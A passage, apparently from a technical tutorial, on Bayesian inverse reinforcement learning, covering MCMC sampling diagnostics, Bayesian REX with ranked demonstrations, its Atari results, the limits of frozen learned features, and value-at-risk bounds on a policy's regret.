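Ramachandran and Amir averaged the draws into one mean reward and planned for that. They proved that the resulting policy has the lowest expected regret. Writing V*(w) for the value of the best policy under w, the expected regret of a policy π is

E[V*(w) − w·Φ] = E[V*(w)] − E[w]·Φ.

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so minimising expected regret means maximising E[w]·Φ, the policy's value under the mean reward. The designer therefore solves one planning problem instead of one for every draw.

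The five hand-picked weight vectors from earlier have a mean of (1, −0.55). Under that mean, the direct route is worth 2.8 and the detour 4, a difference of 1.2. Averaging the regrets under the five vectors gives 2 for the direct route and 0.8 for the detour, which is the same difference.

The theorem as stated covers every p-norm of the losses across starting states, but the proof supports it only when the losses are added or averaged. Under other norms, the ranking of policies also depends on whether large losses at different starting states occur under the same reward, and a policy with a slightly higher average loss can rank above one with a lower average.

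### Step size, burn-in and the number of useful draws

The step size is the main setting of a random-walk sampler. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that large jumps lead to many rejections and small ones to highly correlated draws. A random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps. On the robot's circle, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) are 1.29 radians apart. Covering that distance takes roughly 660 steps of about 0.05 radians, or about seven steps of 0.5 radians.

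Steps need to be smaller when there are more weights. With 64 weights, noise of 0.1 on each has a total length of about 0.8, nearly as long as w, so most proposals point in a very different direction. A common rule of thumb is to adjust σ until the sampler accepts between a fifth and a half of its proposals. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) sampled only the weights in a network's last layer, partly so that the chain would converge faster.

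The first draws reflect the arbitrary starting point, so the designer discards them as *burn-in*. In their 2017 gridworld experiments, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th draw after that, which left 495. They used this spacing, called *thinning*, to reduce the correlation between successive draws.

The *effective sample size* measures how much that correlation costs. If ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart, then n draws give about as precise an average as

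n / (1 + 2Σₜ ρₜ)

independent ones. Suppose neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.99 and the correlation decays geometrically. Then 10,000 draws are worth about 50 independent ones. Keeping every 20th leaves 500 draws, which are still worth about 50. Thinning therefore adds no information, and its benefit is to save work later. That can matter a great deal here, because computing regret takes a planning run for every draw that the designer keeps.

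Fifty effective draws are too few for the robot. In truth, 56 percent of the posterior favours the direct route, but the estimate would have a standard error of 7 percentage points. It could easily fall below 50 percent, which would wrongly imply that most plausible rewards favour the detour. Reducing the error to 1 point takes about 2,500 effective draws. Safety measures need even more, since only two or three of 50 effective draws fall in the worst 5 percent.

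### Several chains and R-hat

A single chain can look settled because it has never left one region. The usual check is to run several chains from widely separated starting points and compare them. For long chains, the statistic *R-hat* is approximately

√(1 + B/W),

where W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chains' means. If the chains agree, B is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. A common standard is to keep running until it falls below 1.01. Suppose two chains for the robot hover around w₂ = 0.6 and w₂ = −0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then W = 0.04, B = 0.72 and R-hat is about 4.4. Each chain alone would suggest that the wet-floor weight is well known, and they would disagree about its sign. Splitting every chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains also catches a slow drift.

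The designer should compute R-hat and the effective sample size for the quantities that the decision depends on, as well as for the individual weights. For the robot, that quantity is w₁ + 4w₂, the difference in value between the two routes. With learned features, the natural quantities to monitor are the values of the candidate policies.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Long flat stretches and few acceptances | Steps too large for a narrow posterior | Reduce σ |
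| Nearly every proposal accepted, with a slow drift | Steps too small | Increase σ or run much longer |
| Start of the chain unlike the rest | Burn-in too short | Discard more draws |
| Chains settle in different places | Separate peaks, or a very slow walk between them | Mix large and small steps, add chains, or use a gradient-based sampler |
| Weights keep growing | Nothing fixes their scale | Normalise them or use a proper prior |

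Lowering β would also smooth the posterior and help a stuck chain move. But it changes the distribution the chain samples from, so it must be justified by how reliable the demonstrator is. R-hat can also fail to reveal a missed peak if every chain misses it, because the chains' samples will still be similar.

### Hamiltonian and Langevin samplers

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient of the log posterior, which a plain random walk does not use, so it can propose distant points that are still likely to be accepted. It treats w as the position of a frictionless ball on a landscape where lower ground is more probable. The sampler gives the ball a random push, simulates its path in small steps using the gradient, and accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes HMC as very sensitive to the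 step size and the path length, because a path that is too long can fold back on itself. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) sets the length automatically by extending the path forwards and backwards until it starts to turn back.

Gradients take little computation for rankings. A preference for run j over run i adds β(1 − p)(Φⱼ − Φᵢ) to the gradient, where p is the preference's current probability under the model. For the robot at (0.8, 0.6), this term is (0.34, 0), which points towards a higher delivery weight and has no wet-floor component. With two weights and one ranking, such a gradient is hardly worth computing. HMC becomes worthwhile with dozens of weights or more, especially when they are strongly correlated and a random walk would move slowly along a narrow ridge. With demonstrated actions, the sampler may have to replan at every small step along the path, so each proposal takes more computation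 and must move far enough to justify it.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) used NUTS in three gridworlds. In the smallest, a 6×6 grid with unknown rewards for mud, water and lava, they combined it with PolicyWalk. In the others, where every state had its own reward, they used ValueWalk, which samples Q-values and computes rewards from them. The step size started at 0.1 and adapted during 100 warm-up steps. They collected 200 draws in the 6×6 grid, 500 in the 8×8 and 1,000 in the 10×10, and kept every other one. A run took between 5 seconds and about 5 minutes on one processor thread. They reran the sampler from scratch after each of 150 new demonstrations, so at 5 minutes per run the largest grid would need about 12 hours.

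*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same warm-up and starting step size, collected 200 draws, and generally thinned them to 50. Fifty draws may be enough for choosing the next demonstration, but only two or three of them would fall in the worst 5 percent. *Human population dynamics as a Bayesian inverse transport problem* (2026), which applies NUTS outside reward learning, ran four parallel chains with 1,000 warm-up steps and 1,000 draws each. Settings like these would be a better starting point for a safety analysis, and running four chains also makes it possible to compute R-hat.

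Langevin sampling is simpler than HMC. Each update moves a little way up the gradient and adds noise:

w ← w + (ε/2) ∇ log P(w | D) + noise with variance ε.

P(D) does not depend on w, so it does not affect the gradient. The stochastic version, SGLD, can estimate the gradient from part of the data. It normally has no accept-or-reject step, so each update takes little computation, but this leaves an error that depends on the step size ε.

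Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, used SGLD to infer what several interacting agents want and how much each cares about the others. One benchmark has four agents, 512 states and five actions, which gives more than 10,000 reward parameters. They judged Metropolis–Hastings and PolicyWalk-style methods too slow at this size. Their model also suits gradient-based sampling because it rewards agents for some randomness, so behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. Under strictly optimal planning, a small change in reward can abruptly switch the best action.

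Planning still took a lot of computation with the gradient. A version that recomputed the agents' equilibrium at every update took about 6,200 seconds, compared with 384 seconds for one that didn't. The evidence for convergence is also weak. Villin and Dimitrakakis shrink the step size as ε₀/(1 + t)^α, with α = 0.05 for rewards in the slower method and 0.5 in the faster one. After 10,000 updates, the step has shrunk by 37 percent in the slower method and 99 percent in the faster one. Neither value of α meets the standard conditions for exact convergence, which require α above 0.5 and at most 1, and Villin and Dimitrakakis give no formal proof for their own setting. When they made the prior on rewards nearly flat, the reward estimates were no better than random guesses. This could be because the data were ambiguous or because the sampler mixed poorly.

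MCMC is still not routine for large problems, even with gradients. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes MCMC as scaling poorly to higher dimensions, and uses it in small gridworlds as the reference for judging a faster approximation.

### When a grid of weights is enough

With very few features, the designer can skip the chain and evaluate the posterior on a fixed list of weight vectors. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) does this for a simulated ground robot that drives over grass, mud and asphalt. Each terrain's weight can be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4³ = 64 reward functions. For each one, the method multiplies the likelihood by the prior and divides by the sum of all 64 products. This gives the exact posterior on that grid without burn-in or convergence checks.

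They said they avoided MCMC because it adds computation during training and because they measured uncertainty with entropy, which is harder to interpret for continuous weights. They also found that 64 reward functions performed well enough. The argument about computation is convincing at this size, since their likelihood requires a planning calculation for each reward function and a chain would need thousands of these calculations.

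The demonstrator drove almost entirely on asphalt, in an area without mud. Ellis and colleagues then tested the robot on three routes with mud, with five runs per route. With a uniform prior, the robot spent 21 percent of its time in mud on one route and none on the other two. With a standard method that learns a single reward, it spent 31, 17 and 90 percent of its time in mud on the three routes. Avoiding mud made the path longer on the second route, where it averaged 436 units, compared with 267 for the standard method.

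The grid explains much of this caution. Ellis and colleagues assign the lowest available weight to any terrain whose normalised entropy reaches 0.99. Mud's entropy was 0.981, just below that threshold, so the robot used its average weight, −0.69. The grid's values are −2, −1, 0 and 1, so a flat distribution over them averages −0.5. If the grid had run from −2 to 2, that average would have been zero, and the robot might have treated mud as harmless. The grid's end points are part of the prior, and the designer should choose them as carefully as any other prior.

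Grids become impractical as features are added. Ellis and colleagues recommend at least as many values per weight as there are features, so that every feature can have a different weight. The grid then has at least 27 reward functions for three features, about 17 million for eight and 10 billion for ten. They suggest MCMC to allow larger differences between weights. For up to three or four features, a grid is usually the better choice, and it is also useful for testing a sampler's code. The robot's weights lie on a circle, so 360 evenly spaced directions reproduce the shares of 76 and 56 percent given earlier. If a long run of the chain gives different shares, the code has a bug or the step size is badly chosen.

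## Making the sampling fast with ranked demonstrations

When it learns from demonstrated actions, the sampler has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. In a small gridworld, that takes a fraction of a second. In an Atari game, where the designer has only screen images and a simulator, solving the problem means training a reinforcement learning agent, which Brown and colleagues say takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor. At ten hours each, 100,000 draws would take more than a century. Starting each training run from an earlier candidate's policy might shorten this, but Brown and colleagues point out that doing so doesn't reliably speed up reinforcement learning.

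Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) produces 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. It learns from ranked demonstrations, and computing the likelihood of a ranking requires no planning. The slowest remaining step is running the neural network that turns images into features, and Bayesian REX does this only once for each recorded state.

### The procedure

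The designer starts with m recorded runs and a list of preferences between pairs of them, and then works through five steps.

1. Pre-train an encoder, which is a network that turns each state into k numbers.
2. Freeze the encoder. Its k outputs become the features φ(s), and the reward is w·φ(s), where w holds the weights of a single last layer.
3. Pass every state of every run through the encoder, add up the features along each run, and store the totals Φ₁, …, Φₘ.
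4. Run Metropolis–Hastings on w alone. For each candidate, compute the m returns w·Φᵢ, then the Bradley–Terry probability of each preference, and multiply these probabilities together.
5. Use the mean or MAP reward to train a policy, or use all the draws to evaluate a policy that already exists.

Suppose the delivery robot's supervisor has ranked three runs, with stored feature counts of (2, 4) for the worst, (1, 0) for the middle one and (3, 1) for the best. With β = 1, two candidates compare as follows.

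| Candidate w | Returns, worst run to best | Probability of all three preferences |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | −0.8, 0.8, 1.8 | 0.57 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 4.0, 0.8, 3.0 | 0.0095 |

Computing each row takes six multiplications and three exponentials. A chain at the first candidate accepts a move to the second about one time in 60.

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues ranked 12 runs by their true game score, which gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. They hid the score and the number of lives from the images. With 64 features and β = 1, they ran the chain for 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every 20th draw after that, which leaves 9,750. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) gives 144 preferences for the five-minute sampling run instead of 66, but 66 is probably right because 12 game runs don't have 144 distinct pairs.

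Their prior, described earlier, rejects weights that give the lowest-ranked run a negative return, but its printed formula contains a misprint. The formula accepts w only if exp(β w·Φ₁) is below zero. An exponential is never negative, so taken literally the prior would rule out every weight vector. The accompanying text makes clear that the intended condition is w·Φ₁ ≥ 0. Half of all directions violate this condition, so a random starting point for the chain must be drawn from those that satisfy it, or the first acceptance ratio will have a zero in the denominator. For the robot, the condition would exclude (0.8, −0.6), by far the better fit of the two candidates, because it gives the worst run a return of −0.8.

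### Where the computation goes

Let T be the number of steps in each run, N the number of proposals, and |R| the number of operations needed to pass one state through the whole reward network. If a proposal could change any weight in the network, it would change the features of every state. The sampler would have to pass all mT states through the network again for each proposal, for a total cost of

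O(mTN|R|).

With a frozen encoder, the sampler does those mT passes once, which costs O(mT|R|). Every later proposal needs only the product of w with each of the m stored vectors, or mk multiplications. The total is then

O(mT|R| + mkN).

Judging by its layer sizes, the Atari encoder needs roughly 5 million multiplications per state. For 12 runs of 1,000 steps and 100,000 proposals, changing the whole network at each proposal would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ multiplications. With the encoder frozen, each state is encoded only once, which takes 6 × 10¹⁰ multiplications in total, and the sampling adds only 8 × 10⁷. The entire chain then needs about as much arithmetic as a single proposal would without freezing.

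The formula leaves out the comparison of pairs, which takes one exponential per preference. This is negligible for 66 preferences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of m. With 64 features, the number of pairs exceeds the number of multiplications, mk, once the designer ranks more than about 130 runs against one another.

The five minutes also exclude two longer jobs, pre-training the encoder on a graphics processor and training a policy on the finished reward. For the policy training, Brown and colleagues ran Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 50 million frames. Bayesian REX therefore still needs reinforcement learning, but only once for each reward the designer wants to optimise. Evaluating an existing policy doesn't need any. Brown and colleagues did this by averaging the feature counts over 100 runs of the policy and multiplying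 the result by the matrix of draws.

Successive draws are also correlated, so a hundred thousand of them are equivalent to far fewer independent draws. For every game except Seaquest, the noise added to each weight had a standard deviation of 0.005, which rotates a vector of 64 weights by about 0.04 radians per step. If the posterior were flat and the sampler accepted every proposal, successive draws would have a correlation of about 0.9992. The 195,000 steps after burn-in would then be equivalent to fewer than 80 independent draws, of which only about four would fall in the worst 5 percent. On the same assumptions, Seaquest's step size of 0.05 would give about 7,000 independent draws.

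The flat posterior is a fair approximation for most of the 64 dimensions. The likelihood depends only on differences between the runs' feature counts, and 12 runs have at most 11 independent differences, however many pairs the designer ranks, so the prior alone determines the posterior in at least 53 directions. The small steps make sampling inefficient in those directions, but the method is fast enough that this is fairly easy to fix. Even without a larger step size, 2,500 effective draws would take about 6 million steps, or a little over five hours at the reported speed.

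Brown and Niekum's 2019 workshop paper, which used an earlier version of the method, included plots of three randomly chosen weights for Breakout that appeared to mix rapidly. These plots are weak evidence about how the later sampler mixes. The 2019 version used the same step size but normalised the weights to unit L1 norm, which makes a typical weight vector much shorter, so each step was about six times larger relative to the vector. It also accepted or rejected candidates without the correction that this asymmetric proposal requires.

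### Training the encoder

A good encoder has to preserve whatever the reward depends on, in a form that a weighted sum can use. The simplest way to train one is to fit a reward network to the rankings and then discard its last layer. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which trains such a network with the Bradley–Terry likelihood to learn a single reward function. Brown and Niekum took their 2019 features from T-REX networks. For some games the resulting posterior ranked policies poorly, and they suspected that the features had overfitted the rankings. With only 12 runs, a network can learn many visual patterns that separate good runs from bad ones by chance.

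Brown and colleagues therefore combined the ranking task with four self-supervised tasks, whose correct answers come from the recordings themselves.

| Task | What the network predicts | What the features must preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | The action taken between two successive states | What the player controls |
| Forward dynamics | The next state's features, given the action, repeated for five steps | Short-term changes in the game |
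| Temporal distance | The number of steps between two states of the same run | Long-term progress |
| Variational autoencoder | The original images, from the features alone | As much of the picture as possible |

Features that never change could solve the forward task perfectly, so that task would be useless alone, but such features would fail the other tasks. The ranking task and all the self-supervised tasks except the autoencoder have only one linear layer on top of the features, which encourages the encoder to represent useful information in a form that a linear reward can use. The inverse and forward tasks require a record of the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX does not need.

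The encoder receives four successive greyscale frames so that it can detect motion. Brown and colleagues trained it on 60,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 steps long, from the same 12 runs they later used for sampling. For Enduro, a racing game, they instead used 10,000 pairs of whole runs, thinned by skipping frames, because short snippets had not worked for T-REX.

They then tested which tasks mattered. Each entry in the table below is the higher of two average game scores, one for a policy trained on the mean reward and one for a policy trained on the MAP reward. All three versions used the rankings during sampling and differed only in how the encoder was trained.

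| Game | Best demonstration | Ranking task only | Self-supervised tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

Self-supervised features alone failed badly on the space shooter Beam Rider and on Enduro, and fell short of the best demonstration on Space Invaders. Features that are good for reconstructing a screen or predicting an action can still lack a linear combination that tracks the score. In Enduro, the player gains a point for passing a car and loses one for being passed, and either event might change only a few pixels.

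The case for adding self-supervised tasks to the ranking task is weaker. Brown and colleagues report that the combination did better on three of five games, but the gain on Enduro is 9 points, and that policy's scores in individual games had a standard deviation of 89. The only large gain is on Beam Rider, and there is a similarly large loss on Space Invaders. The ranking-only result on Beam Rider suggests that overfitted features were not the only problem in 2019, when the better of the two policies scored 1,843 on that game. By 2020 the method also had a new prior and a different normalisation.

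### Scores on Atari

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with T-REX and with Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), a 2016 method that trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. These were the average game scores in 2020.

| Game | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, MAP reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
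| Breakout | 390.7 | 393.1 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 487.7 | 135.0 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 734.7 | 606.0 | 747.3 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

Both Bayesian REX policies beat the best demonstration in every game, though one did so by only 6 points on Seaquest. The better of the two also beat T-REX in three games. This is good evidence that restricting the sampler to the last layer did not ruin the reward.

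Whether sampling improved the reward is less clear. The T-REX scores are the best of three training runs, which favours T-REX, while taking the better of two policies favours Bayesian REX. T-REX also squashed rewards into the range from 0 to 1 before passing them to PPO, whereas Bayesian REX left them unsquashed because this worked better. On Breakout, the 2019 version of Bayesian REX had already scored 392.5 and 419.7 with features from T-REX's networks, so the improvement in that game can't be due to the new encoder, but it might be due to the unsquashed rewards.

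GAIL failed despite having some advantages. Because it can't learn from rankings and is sensitive to poor demonstrations, it received ten runs from the policy that had produced the best demonstration. It also received the demonstrator's actions. But its settings were tuned on Breakout and Pong with expert demonstrations, and it tries to match the demonstrator, which is a poor objective when the demonstrator is mediocre and performance is measured by score.

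The choice of games made the test easier. The T-REX experiments had covered eight games, and Brown and colleagues used the five in which the learned reward had extrapolated accurately. On Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored longer games with no clear winner, and on Hero it scored zero. A posterior would be most useful in games like these, where a single reward function is misleading.

It is also uncertain which Bayesian REX column is the mean reward and which is the MAP reward. The labels above follow the main results table, but the ablation table swaps the mean and MAP scores for the combined features in all five games. On Enduro, the mean reward scores 487.7 in one table and 135.0 in the other. Separate evaluations of the trained policies on Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders agree with the main table, while the discussion of Enduro and a comparison with other uncertainty methods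 agree with the ablation. The main table is more likely to be correct. Still, these scores shouldn't settle which reward to optimise, especially as the MAP reward did better in four of the five games in 2019. The argument for the mean reward is that it has lower expected regret under the posterior, and this doesn't depend on the Atari results.

### What ranked runs give up

Bayesian REX is faster than standard Bayesian IRL, but it needed more demonstrations to do as well in the gridworld experiments described earlier. Its average regret was 1.779 with two ranked random runs, compared with 0.044 for standard Bayesian IRL with two optimal runs, though it had caught up by ten runs.

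It caught up because comparisons accumulate quickly. Two runs give a single pair, five give 10, ten give 45 and thirty give 435.

Ten runs will not always be enough. These gridworlds had four features, so five runs can provide four independent differences in feature counts, enough to constrain every weight. The Atari experiments had 64 features, which would require at least 65 runs to constrain in the same way, but Brown and colleagues had only 12. The runs also have to differ in the features that matter.

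Bayesian IRL did better than Bayesian REX when all the demonstrations were optimal. Bayesian REX needs rankings, so Brown and colleagues generated random runs and labelled them worse than the demonstrations. With 30 demonstrations, Bayesian REX had a regret of 0.034, against 0.006 for Bayesian IRL, and it had stopped improving after 20. Many reward functions score expert behaviour above random wandering but differ on which of two competent routes is best, and more comparisons with random runs don't resolve that difference.

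Brown describes a method called Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which clones the demonstrator's behaviour, then replaces some of the cloned policy's actions with random ones. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more. For Atari, Brown used five noise levels, from 2 percent random actions to 100 percent, with 20 runs at each. D-REX learns a single reward function for each task, and the policies trained on these rewards beat the best demonstration in eight of nine Atari and simulated-robot tasks. A Bayesian REX sampler could use the same rankings, provided that extra noise makes the behaviour worse. This condition could fail if the cloned policy drives a robot through a puddle, because a robot that hardly moves because of noise might look better.

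The main Atari experiments ranked runs by the true score, so they left out another source of error, which is human ranking. In the T-REX experiments, paid online workers watched pairs of runs and chose the better one, with six judgments per pair. The researchers took the most common answer and discarded ties and "not sure" verdicts. Brown reports that agreement with the true score then ranged from 88 percent on Breakout to 59 percent on Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games, but on Enduro its score fell from 586.8 with true rankings to 0.03 with human ones. Errors like these are a good reason to lower β.

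*GANs, Adversarial IRL, and Bayesian Reward Learning*, a set of lecture slides, recommends Bayesian IRL when the demonstrations are optimal and the planner is fast. It recommends Bayesian REX when the demonstrations are suboptimal but ranked, the planner is slow, or there is no model of the environment. This advice is sensible, but a handful of rankings will leave most of the reward undetermined.

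### Uncertainty about the frozen features

Bayesian REX draws w as though the encoder were known to be correct. If θ stands for the encoder's parameters, a full Bayesian analysis would sample both from

P(w, θ | D) = P(w | θ, D) P(θ | D).

Bayesian REX instead picks one encoder, θ̂, and samples from P(w | θ̂, D). The law of total variance shows what this leaves out. For the value V of a given policy,

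Var(V) = E[Var(V | θ)] + Var(E[V | θ]).

The first term is the average spread that remains when the encoder is fixed, and the draws of w estimate it for the one encoder used. The second term measures how much the policy's expected value varies across plausible encoders. The chain does not estimate this second term, however long it runs.

Suppose the delivery robot learns its features from camera images recorded on a dry day. Its encoder might give polished floor and wet floor the same features, because both are shiny and nothing in the recordings distinguishes them. Then w·φ(wet) = w·φ(polished) for every w. All 100,000 draws of w therefore give crossing a puddle the same reward as crossing polished floor, which looks just like certainty that the two are equally good. A designer could notice that a hand-written list of features has none for wetness, but could not notice this by looking at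 the encoder's 64 unnamed numbers.

Using the same 12 runs twice can also make the posterior too narrow. Pre-training selects features that separate the better runs from the worse ones, and the likelihood then treats the same rankings as new evidence about the weights on those features. If a visual pattern matched the rankings by coincidence, the posterior may assign a high probability to that pattern affecting the reward.

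Pre-training also affects the prior. A uniform distribution over directions of w treats the 64 features alike, but pre-training doesn't ensure that their scales are comparable. If one feature's values are ten times larger than another's, so is its possible effect on the reward. Since the Atari rankings leave at least 53 directions constrained only by the prior, much of the spread in a policy's value can depend on the scales that pre-training happened to produce.

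Some of the learned features seem to reflect the purpose of the game. In Enduro, Brown and colleagues found features that rose when the player passed a car and others that fell when a car passed the player. In Breakout, breaking a brick often produced a small spike. But many of the Breakout features drifted steadily as the game went on, in effect measuring how much time had passed. The temporal task directly encourages this. The ranking task may encourage it too, because Brown and colleagues followed the T-REX rule that the snippet from the better run must not start earlier than the snippet from the worse one.

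Features that track time worsen the run-length problem described earlier, because the better Atari runs usually lasted longer. Brown and colleagues found that a policy that did nothing could get a high predicted return.

New rankings only partly solve the problem. The designer can add a run, rank it and rerun the chain in minutes, but the encoder stays the same. If the encoder gives wet and polished floor the same features, no ranking can separate them until the designer retrains the encoder on images that include wet floor. Training several encoders from different random starting points and running a chain on each would give a rough estimate of the missing variance, but this would fail if no recording showed the difference. Brown and colleagues say their safety bounds depend on good pre-training, a rapidly mixing chain and accurate preferences, and they leave detecting missing features to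 future work.

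## Bounding how badly a policy could do

Multiplying each draw by a policy's feature counts gives a list of possible values for that policy. A designer deciding whether to use the policy wants one cautious number from this list. The mean can be good even when the policy does terribly under a few draws, provided it does very well under most. The worst value can be too cautious, and it tends to fall as the sampler runs because a longer chain reaches stranger rewards. Value at risk (VaR), which Brown and Niekum borrowed from finance, is a compromise between the two.

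For a loss Z, such as regret, the VaR at level α is

VaR_α(Z) = inf{z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α},

the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability α. At α = 0.95, rewards that give the policy a larger regret than this have at most 5 percent of the posterior probability between them. For a return X, where low values are the bad ones, the definition turns round:

VaR_α(X) = sup{x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ α}.

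VaR does not depend on how large the regret gets beyond the cutoff. If a policy's regret is 3 at the cutoff, its VaR is 3 whether the worst draws give 4 or 400. Brown and colleagues give this as one reason to optimise CVaR, the average over the tail, rather than VaR.

### An upper limit on regret or a lower limit on return

Brown and Niekum bound a policy's regret from above. The policy can come from any source, such as a programmer who tuned it by hand or a system that learned it on another task. Given the policy's feature counts Φ and N draws from the posterior, they compute the bound as follows.

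1. For each draw w, find V*(w), the value of the best policy for that reward.
2. Compute the regret Z = V*(w) − w·Φ.
3. Sort the N regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Report the regret a little above the 95 percent position. The extra margin allows for the limited number of draws.

The first step requires solving a planning problem for every draw. With demonstrated actions, this takes little extra computation, because the sampler has already computed the optimal Q-values to get the likelihood, and V*(w) follows from them. With rankings, the designer would have to do all the planning from scratch, and computing 1,000 regrets for an Atari game would take over a year on one graphics processor. Planning errors are also dangerous, because a planner that stops short of the best policy makes both V*(w) and the bound on regret too low.

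For ranked data, Brown and colleagues bound the return from below instead. They stack the N draws as the rows of a matrix W, which has one column for each of the k features. Multiplying W by Φ, the policy's expected feature counts, gives the policy's return under every draw, and they use the 5th percentile of these returns as the bound. In a problem with |S| states, evaluating one policy exactly takes on the order of |S|³ operations, so evaluating it separately under each draw would take N|S|³. Computing Φ once reduces this to |S|³ + Nk. With 1,000 states, 64 features and 100,000 draws, that is about 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹⁴.

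In a large environment, the designer must estimate Φ from simulated runs, and sampling more reward functions does not reduce the error in that estimate. For the version of the robot's detour that delivers eight packages on half its runs and none on the rest, an average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.4 packages. The designer multiplies every row of W by the same estimate of Φ, so if the simulated runs happened to go well, the estimated return is too high under every sampled reward function that values deliveries.

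The same matrix product can compare a new policy with one already in use. Using the difference between their feature counts in the product gives the gain or loss from switching under each sampled reward function, again without planning. This is often the most practical measure when the designer trusts the current policy and is considering a replacement.

### Why return and regret can favour different policies

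Five equally likely draws of unit length show how the two measures can conflict. Regret here is relative to the better of the robot's two routes.

| Draw (w₁, w₂) | Direct route, return | Detour, return | Direct route, regret | Detour, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 6.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 3.8 |
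| (0.6, −0.8) | −0.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.8 | 3.04 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| Worst | −0.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

Each draw has a probability of 20 percent, so the VaR at 0.95 is the worst entry in each column. The detour has the higher worst-case return (2.4 against −0.2), but the direct route has the lower worst-case regret (2.6 against 3.8).

The last two draws show how return differs from regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible return. The detour returns 2.4 under both draws. Under (0.6, −0.8), that is the best the robot can do, so the regret is zero. Under (0.6, 0.8), the direct route would have returned 6.2, so the regret is 3.8.

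The means cannot disagree in this way. The direct route is ahead by 0.76 on both because the average value of the best route does not depend on which policy the designer is judging. Results in the tail can disagree because each policy has its own worst draw, and the best route's value differs between those draws.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, defend judging a policy by its regret rather than its worst return. They consider a set of possible rewards, without assigning them probabilities, and look for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy has regret under a reward only if some other policy does better under that same reward. They argue that choosing by worst return leads to conservative policies, because a reward under which every policy does badly can dominate the choice.

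For a safety decision, though, regret can give too much weight to missed opportunities. Both of the detour's large regrets come from draws in which wet floor is desirable, so they measure only the reward missed by avoiding it. If the designer knows that wet floor is never good and excludes those two draws, the detour's worst regret falls to 1 while the direct route's remains 2.6, and both measures favour the detour. The disagreement in the table therefore comes from a prior that treats wet floor as equally likely to be good or bad. The draws that produce the worst cases are worth checking before choosing between the measures.

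All five draws give deliveries a positive weight, so they understate how badly the robot could do. After the supervisor's one ranking, with β = 1 and a uniform prior on the circle, about 24 percent of the posterior has a negative delivery weight. The VaR of the return at 0.95 is about −5.8 for the direct route and −3.3 for the detour. The VaR of the regret is about 4.0 for the direct route and 4.1 for the detour, close to the maximum possible value of 4.12, so one comparison between two equally wet runs provides almost no basis for a guarantee.

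To put regret on an interpretable scale, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide it by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random:

normalised regret = (V* − V) / (V* − V_random).

Suppose a robot wandering at random delivers one package and crosses two wet stretches. Under (0.8, −0.6) it returns −0.4, while the detour returns 3.2 and the direct route 1.6. The direct route's normalised regret is therefore 1.6/3.6, or 44 percent. Unlike the percentage of the best policy's value described earlier, this figure does not change when a fixed bonus is added to every run's return. The ratio is unstable for draws under which random behaviour does almost as well as the best policy, because the denominator is then close to zero.

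### Allowing for a limited number of draws

With 1,000 draws, the obvious estimate of the 95% VaR of regret is the 950th smallest regret. This estimate can be too low if the sample happens to include too few reward functions under which the policy has high regret. Brown and Niekum therefore choose a value further up the sorted list, so that they can be confident, at a level 1 − δ, that it is at least as large as the true VaR.

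To see how far to go, let v be the true VaR and Y_j the jth smallest regret in the list. For a continuous distribution, each independent draw has a regret below v with probability α. The number of draws below v is then a binomial count, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. Y_j exceeds v exactly when no more than j − 1 draws fall below v, so

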